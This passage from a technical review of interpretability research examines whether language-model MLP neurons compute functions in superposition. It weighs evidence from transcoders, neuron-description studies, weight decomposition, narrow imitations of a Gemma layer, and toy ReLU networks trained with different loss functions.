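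The 2.9% limit applies to all the layers together and is much stricter than the standard transcoders usually meet. Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoder for Gemma 2 2B raised the loss by 0.53% when it replaced just one layer. A few dozen neurons may therefore match a transcoder, even though a dense layer needs thousands to keep the model's predictions nearly unchanged.

Superposed functions could lie in the weaker of those thousands of activations. In the random-subset layer, a function spread over 100 neurons adds a little to each one, and many more neurons fire as more variables turn on. With ten variables on, about 26% of the neurons are active, which is close to the share that Gemma's larger models need. This match means that Gemma's activity is not too sparse for superposed computation, but it is not evidence of superposition, since neurons with one function each could also be weakly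 active in large numbers.

A small rise in average loss is also compatible with serious damage to rare functions. If removing the weak activations doubled the loss on 2.9% of otherwise typical tokens and changed nothing on the rest, the average would rise by 2.9%. If the extra functions exist, most of them probably matter on only a small fraction of tokens. To detect damage to them, one would have to measure the loss before and after removing the weak activations on texts that need a particular rare function, such as those containing a given word pair.

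The choice of model matters too. A mixture-of-experts layer has many neurons, so it has less need to compute in superposition. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens among its experts. When a simple clustering method sorted the same tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose choice of experts depends less on the token's identity.

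### How many jobs a neuron has

Tigges and colleagues also examined what makes each neuron fire and how later parts of the model use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into modes, which are distinct roles in the model's computation. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the others. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text.

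Random text is an easy comparison, because a rough description is enough to rule most of it out. Tigges and colleagues also set a harder task, simulating a neuron's activations token by token from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. They say some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

All of this applies mainly to strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how coherent neurons and transcoder latents are by showing Claude Haiku 4.5 ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asking which unit a new text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as latents when the texts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. This could be because a neuron's weaker activations come from its small part in many other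 functions, as supporters of superposed computation would expect. But a neuron with only one function could produce the same result if it responded weakly to loosely related text.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. If two concepts are part of the vector that a neuron writes, the neuron adds both whenever it fires. The low rate is therefore good evidence against the idea that neurons combine two or three unrelated functions, each with its own recognisable output. It is weaker evidence against the idea that functions are spread over a hundred neurons, because each function's share of a neuron's output might be too small to recognise.

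A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that adding the output vectors of selected neurons steered a model about as effectively as trained methods did. These neurons' outputs evidently have meaningful effects on later layers, but the neurons were chosen for their clear roles, so the result is little evidence about the rest.

Even if each neuron has only one function, a combination of neurons can represent something that none of them represents alone. The "red" latents in Gemma 3 4B may be an example. Facts are a much larger group of examples, since they usually depend on many neurons. We could not tell from a list of each neuron's function how many facts a linear readout could recover from the neurons' combined output.

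### Neurons that grow related offshoots

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire proposed in October 2026 that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things respond to things with a common origin. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take "iy" and "do it yourself" for an arbitrary mixture.

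In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of sign-split neurons have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay presents these ideas as a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as a single job and on how far one looks into weak activations, which tend to add related uses. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

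Cammarata offers an alternative to the packing hypothesis, and thinks that a network without enough neurons learns coarser functions. In versions of an image model that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller ones had neurons such as a single detector for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If MLP layers in language models do the same, a wide transcoder could have a latent for each kind of car even though the layer has only the general detector.

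That would be another case of latents dividing up a neuron's function. But the evidence about size comes from image models, which have far fewer categories to recognise than a language model has phrases and facts. An offshoot may also be more than a subdivision. If other neurons distinguish "diy" from "iy" well enough for a linear read-off to separate them, the layer might still have computed both.

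### Splitting the weights into components

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for a model's functions in its weights, without assuming that they correspond to neurons. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components plus a small remainder:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Component c reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

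A second network estimates each component's importance on each token, from 0 to 1. A component with a score of 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. Training lowers the scores so that as few components as possible count as important. To check the scores, Bushnaq and colleagues remove unimportant components in many combinations, including some chosen adversarially to do the most damage. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and report that it gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, with less feature splitting.

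This decomposition has fewer live components than neurons, which Linsefors, one of the paper's co-authors, cites as evidence against superposition in MLP neurons. If each component were one function, the count would be direct evidence against superposed computation, at least in that small model.

But a layer can compute far more functions than its input matrix has components. In the random-subset layer, the input matrix has one column for each of the 1,000 variables, and each column connects its variable to the roughly 1,000 neurons whose subsets contain it. Taking each column as a component gives a perfect decomposition, because when two variables are on, removing any component other than their two changes nothing. The matrix therefore has a tenth as many components as the layer has neurons, although the layer computes 499,500 ANDs. The ANDs arise in the nonlinearity that follows the matrix,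 so the number of components in the matrix doesn't measure how many ANDs the layer computes.

The layer's output matrix is a better place to look, because it might need a separate component for each AND that later layers use. But interference could lead the method to miss these components. When two variables are on, 1,996 of the wrong ANDs also have readings of about 0.1, so removing their components slightly changes the output. Suppose that 1,000 such components each push a prediction up or down by 0.01, in equal numbers. Removing a random half of them typically shifts the prediction by about 0.16, but an adversary that removes only the 500 pushing it up lowers it by 5. Training against such an adversary would discourage a decomposition into many overlapping components, even if the layer had computed all the ANDs. A low count from this method is therefore stronger evidence against many cleanly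 separable functions than against many noisy ones.

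## Tests on networks whose computation is known

Nobody has a list of the functions that a language model's MLP layer computes, so researchers can't check a latent against the function it is supposed to represent. They compare latents with neurons, derivatives or other training runs instead, and those comparisons can mislead if the layer computes in superposition. When the layer's computation is known, researchers can check latents directly. They did this on a very small scale with the absolute-value and Boolean models, and in both they found latents with no counterpart in the layer. Larger tests use layers that process real text, or networks trained on a fixed list of functions.

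### A language model with known neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the layer's output at a given token, so the output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The neurons are also easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly judged whether the neuron fired in a new text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary model.

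The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 latents and kept eight active, so each could have had one latent per neuron. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. For each neuron, the researchers also found the latent whose output vector was most similar to the neuron's. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder still did better when they changed the number of active latents or the rule for choosing them. This is good evidence that imitating a layer recovers its parts better than reconstructing its output does.

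But the match was imperfect even though the transcoder had the same form as the layer, the right number of latents, and an error of only about 1%. A vector with a similarity of 0.709 to another shares only half of its squared length with it. The average similarity was lower, at 0.564, for the directions the neurons read, while the best of 8,192 random directions would reach about 0.24. These averages may combine close matches for common neurons with poor matches for rare neurons, which contribute little to the error. Either way, a very accurate transcoder can still have many latents that differ from the layer's own units.

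The experiment used equal numbers of latents and neurons, so it doesn't show what happens when a dictionary has more latents than the layer has neurons. One could train transcoders with 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 latents on the same layer. If about 8,000 latents accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's output at every width, a high count in another model would be more informative. If the number in use grew with the width, the count would mostly reflect the chosen width.

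Success on this layer also doesn't show that transcoders can separate functions computed in superposition. The layer's 8,192 neurons write into only 256 dimensions, so its outputs are heavily superposed, but each neuron still computes its own function. A transcoder can therefore reproduce the layer exactly by copying the neurons. In a layer that computes in superposition, copying the neurons would not separate the functions. A transcoder that recovered only the intended functions would also leave out the interference between them, and its training objective would penalize the omission.

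The researchers came closer to such a layer when they trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the original MLP, which had 8,192. The small MLP's normalised error was 0.078. When a given original neuron was active, about 20 neurons accounted for 80% of the small layer's average activity, and each small-layer neuron was associated mainly with about 150 original neurons. One small-layer neuron responded in connection with body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

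This may not show that many functions share a few neurons, because the associations come from average activity, and original neurons that often fire together had similar associations. A neuron can also respond to unrelated things without superposition, as in Shi and colleagues' example of perpendicular feature directions that are rotated relative to the neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina did not check how accurately a linear read-off recovers each original neuron's activation, which is necessary to find out whether the small layer computes the original functions. They also did not take the possible next step of training a transcoder on the small layer and comparing its latents with the 8,192 original neurons.

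### Squeezing a Gemma layer into fewer neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski did a similar experiment on a real layer, an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B with 10,240 neurons. They trained gated MLPs of four widths to imitate it on web text. They counted an original neuron as matched if its cosine similarity with some neuron in the imitation was above 0.7 for both what the neurons read and what they wrote. The last column of the table assumes that each matched neuron has its own counterpart.

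| Neurons in the imitation | Original neurons matched | Share of the imitation's neurons that match one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 73% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7% |

Even an imitation with the same architecture and width failed to match more than a quarter of the neurons. Over the whole range of widths, the number of matches fell about 80-fold, while the FVU rose less than sevenfold, from 0.023 to 0.152. The imitations, especially the narrower ones, tended to match the original neurons with the strongest activations.

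Most neurons in the narrow imitations didn't match an original neuron, so the imitations must approximate the output in some way other than copying the strongest neurons and dropping the rest. One possibility is that they compute in superposition. Another is that the original neurons often fire together, so one new neuron can replace several.

To look for functions that the imitation kept without a matching neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the output along each original neuron's output direction. They took the difference in average output between tokens where that neuron was among the 32 most active and all other tokens, then divided it by the standard deviation. They counted the neuron as represented if the imitation preserved at least 70% of this standardized difference.

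In the imitation with 2,560 neurons, about 7% of the original neurons were represented without a match, and 9% were represented with a match under a more lenient standard. Together, these are about 1,600 neurons, fewer than the imitation has. So even if each counts as a computed function, the experiment doesn't show that the imitation computes more functions than it has neurons. But the 70% threshold is strict, and the imitation may represent other original neurons less accurately.

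A second check gave weaker support. Shabalin and Piotrowski predicted each original neuron's activation from all the activations in the imitation. The predictions explained a median of 86% of the variance for matched neurons and 62% for those represented without a match. For neurons with neither a match nor high separation, chosen to have similar activation strengths, the predictions still explained 53%.

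A neuron can count as represented even when no single neuron in the imitation matches it. Neuron 4300, for example, fires on an opening bracket that begins an aside, and it makes tokens containing an opening bracket more likely. The closest of the imitation's 2,560 neurons has a similarity of only 0.256. Neuron 1224 of the imitation fires on brackets before citations, but it writes in a different direction and reduces the separation for neuron 4300 by 6.2. The full imitation still has a separation of +1.8, so its other neurons must together contribute about +8.0.

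The largest contributions came from neurons for punctuation and digits. Neuron 2188, a neuron for em dashes, contributed +3.1, more than the total for the whole imitation. Neuron 4300 was among the 32 most active on 87 of the 100 tokens where neuron 2188 fired most strongly. Neuron 2188 also pushed the output in the right direction for several other original neurons.

This looks more like approximation by correlated neurons than superposed computation. Em dashes and brackets both introduce asides, so a neuron that detects one can produce some of the output for the other. In the pairwise AND construction, by contrast, the read-off separates pairs even when they share neurons. To show something similar here, the imitation's output would have to distinguish brackets that begin asides from em dashes and from brackets before citations. It can achieve high separation without doing so, because separation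 compares neuron 4300's tokens with all other tokens, most of which contain neither brackets nor em dashes. Several imperfect neurons could still combine into an accurate detector, as Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest, but this case doesn't show that they do.

### The 100 functions that 50 neurons seemed to compute

Researchers can also choose the functions and train a network to compute them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs xᵢ. Most of the inputs were zero at any time, and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons, so the neurons seemed to need to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

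A network without superposition could compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the others. Ignoring one costs an average squared error of

½ ∫₋₁¹ ReLU(x)² dx = 1/6

whenever its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network did better, with a loss of about 0.06, and treated all 100 inputs alike. When Braun and colleagues applied an early method for splitting weights into components, they found a component for each of the 100 functions. They were cautious about the result and called it "compressed computation", because they suspected that it might not depend on sparse inputs as much as computation in superposition should.

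Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the residual connection. The network represents its inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so reading one input back out also picks up a little of the others. To reach the target, the neurons must therefore produce

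yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

where the entries of M cancel the overlaps. This seems to make the task harder, but the network's advantage depended on it. With M set to zero, the trained network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. In the forum post that first presented this work in June 2025, Jai, Sara and colleagues (the same team) reported that the loss fell almost linearly as they increased a small M from zero.

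Bhagat and colleagues tested whether M was needed only to guide training towards a superposed solution. They trained a network with M, then continued training it on targets without M, and the loss immediately returned to the level of the simple solution. They also found that the 50 neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions M favoured most. A network they derived from M alone, without training, also had a loss below 0.083 for some sizes of M, though not as low as the trained network's. They haven't fully worked out how the trained network works, which is why their title includes the word "probably".

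The dispute shows that researchers can know a network's task without knowing how the network performs it. It also weakens the use of decomposition methods as evidence of computation in superposition. One method returned 100 components, one for each intended function, for a network with 50 neurons, even though the network probably didn't achieve its low loss by computing those functions in superposition.

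### Changing the loss

A commenter on the forum post suggested a task that penalizes outlier errors more heavily. Suppose three features must pass through two neurons, and exactly one feature is active at a time, with strength 1. If each neuron carries one feature and the third is lost, the total squared error is 0 for two of the features and 1 for the other, for an average of ⅓. If the features instead point 120 degrees apart, the best readout gives ⅔ for the active feature and −⅓ for the other two. All three errors have size ⅓, so the total squared error is 3 × 1/9 = ⅓, the same as in the first arrangement. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead of squared, the first arrangement still averages ⅓, but the second has a lower total of 3 × 1/81 = 1/27.

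Linda and Phil, in *If you're training any type of toy model of superposition*, worked through cases like this for squared error. They expect the tie to hold generally when one feature is active, but they haven't proved it. They conclude that squared error doesn't push a network towards superposition, so anything else that favours separate neurons can lead the network to use them instead.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the latter of whom also took part in the two earlier studies, removed the residual connection, and with it M, and trained the 50-neuron network to minimize the fourth power of the error. With squared error, their network computed half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the simple solution. Every exponent above 2 that they tried gave similar results.

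They then worked out most of the mechanism. Each function uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. To confirm this, they placed one input's activations on the neurons belonging to another input. For every pair they could test, the network's strongest output was then the second input's function. They also built networks by hand, giving each function five neurons and keeping the overlaps small. The best had only 1.12 times the loss of the trained network, so the exact choice of neurons matters little.

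The 28-fold advantage is also too large to come from a linear shortcut. Even a network that could output half of every input, which 50 neurons can't do for 100 independent inputs, would have an error of |x|/2, whose fourth power averages 1/80. The simple solution's average is 1/20, so this network would be four times better than the simple solution but seven times worse than the trained network. This is strong evidence that training can produce superposed computation, at least with two functions per neuron and an average of two active inputs.

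It is less clear whether training does this in language models. They learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct next token. In Linda and Phil's smallest experiments, cross-entropy produced superposition more clearly than any other loss they tried, but those networks only had to store features. Transcoders and both sets of narrow imitations above learn mainly from squared error, so a narrow imitation may share neurons less than the same layer would if trained on text.

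*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) extended the comparison to networks with up to 400 neurons and included untrained networks with random weights. The table gives the results for 400 neurons and 800 features. Interference is measured relative to the lowest possible amount, and the last column gives the number of active features that a read-off can identify with that arrangement.

| Network | Interference | Active features |
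|---|---|---|
| Trained with fourth powers | 1.0001 | 10 |
| Untrained | 1.0025 | 8 |
| Trained with squared error | 32.3 | 1 |

Random weights produce almost as little interference as trained ones, so low interference doesn't show that training arranged the features. Training with fourth powers increased the number of features the network could handle at once, but the advantage over random weights shrank from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400.

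### What a good fit can establish

A low error doesn't reliably show how many functions a network computes, even when the functions are known. On Braun and colleagues' ReLU task without M, a network that computes no nonlinear functions and only outputs half of every input has an average squared error of 1/12, the same as a network that computes 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50.

Li and colleagues point out that a layer can have an extremely low average error over all its functions and still compute at least one of them incorrectly on most inputs. A layer that computed the 34 billion pairwise ANDs of 262,144 variables with an error rate of one in a billion would still get about 34 of them wrong per input. They recommend that anyone who claims to have found computation in superposition specify which standard of accuracy the layer meets.

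The evidence for the fourth-power network is stronger because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could check each function separately and confirm which neurons it used by changing the activations. For a language model, one would also need to show that later layers use each function.

The Gemma imitations show that the number of units counted by fitting a replacement to a layer can vary widely. A gated MLP with 1,280 neurons left 15.2% of its layer's variance unexplained. On another layer of the same model, a transcoder with about 260,000 latents, 32 of them active per token, left 19.5%. The errors aren't strictly comparable because the layers differ, but the transcoder used about 200 times as many units for similar accuracy. The limit on active latents probably explains much of this difference, since all the neurons in the narrow MLP can contribute on every token.
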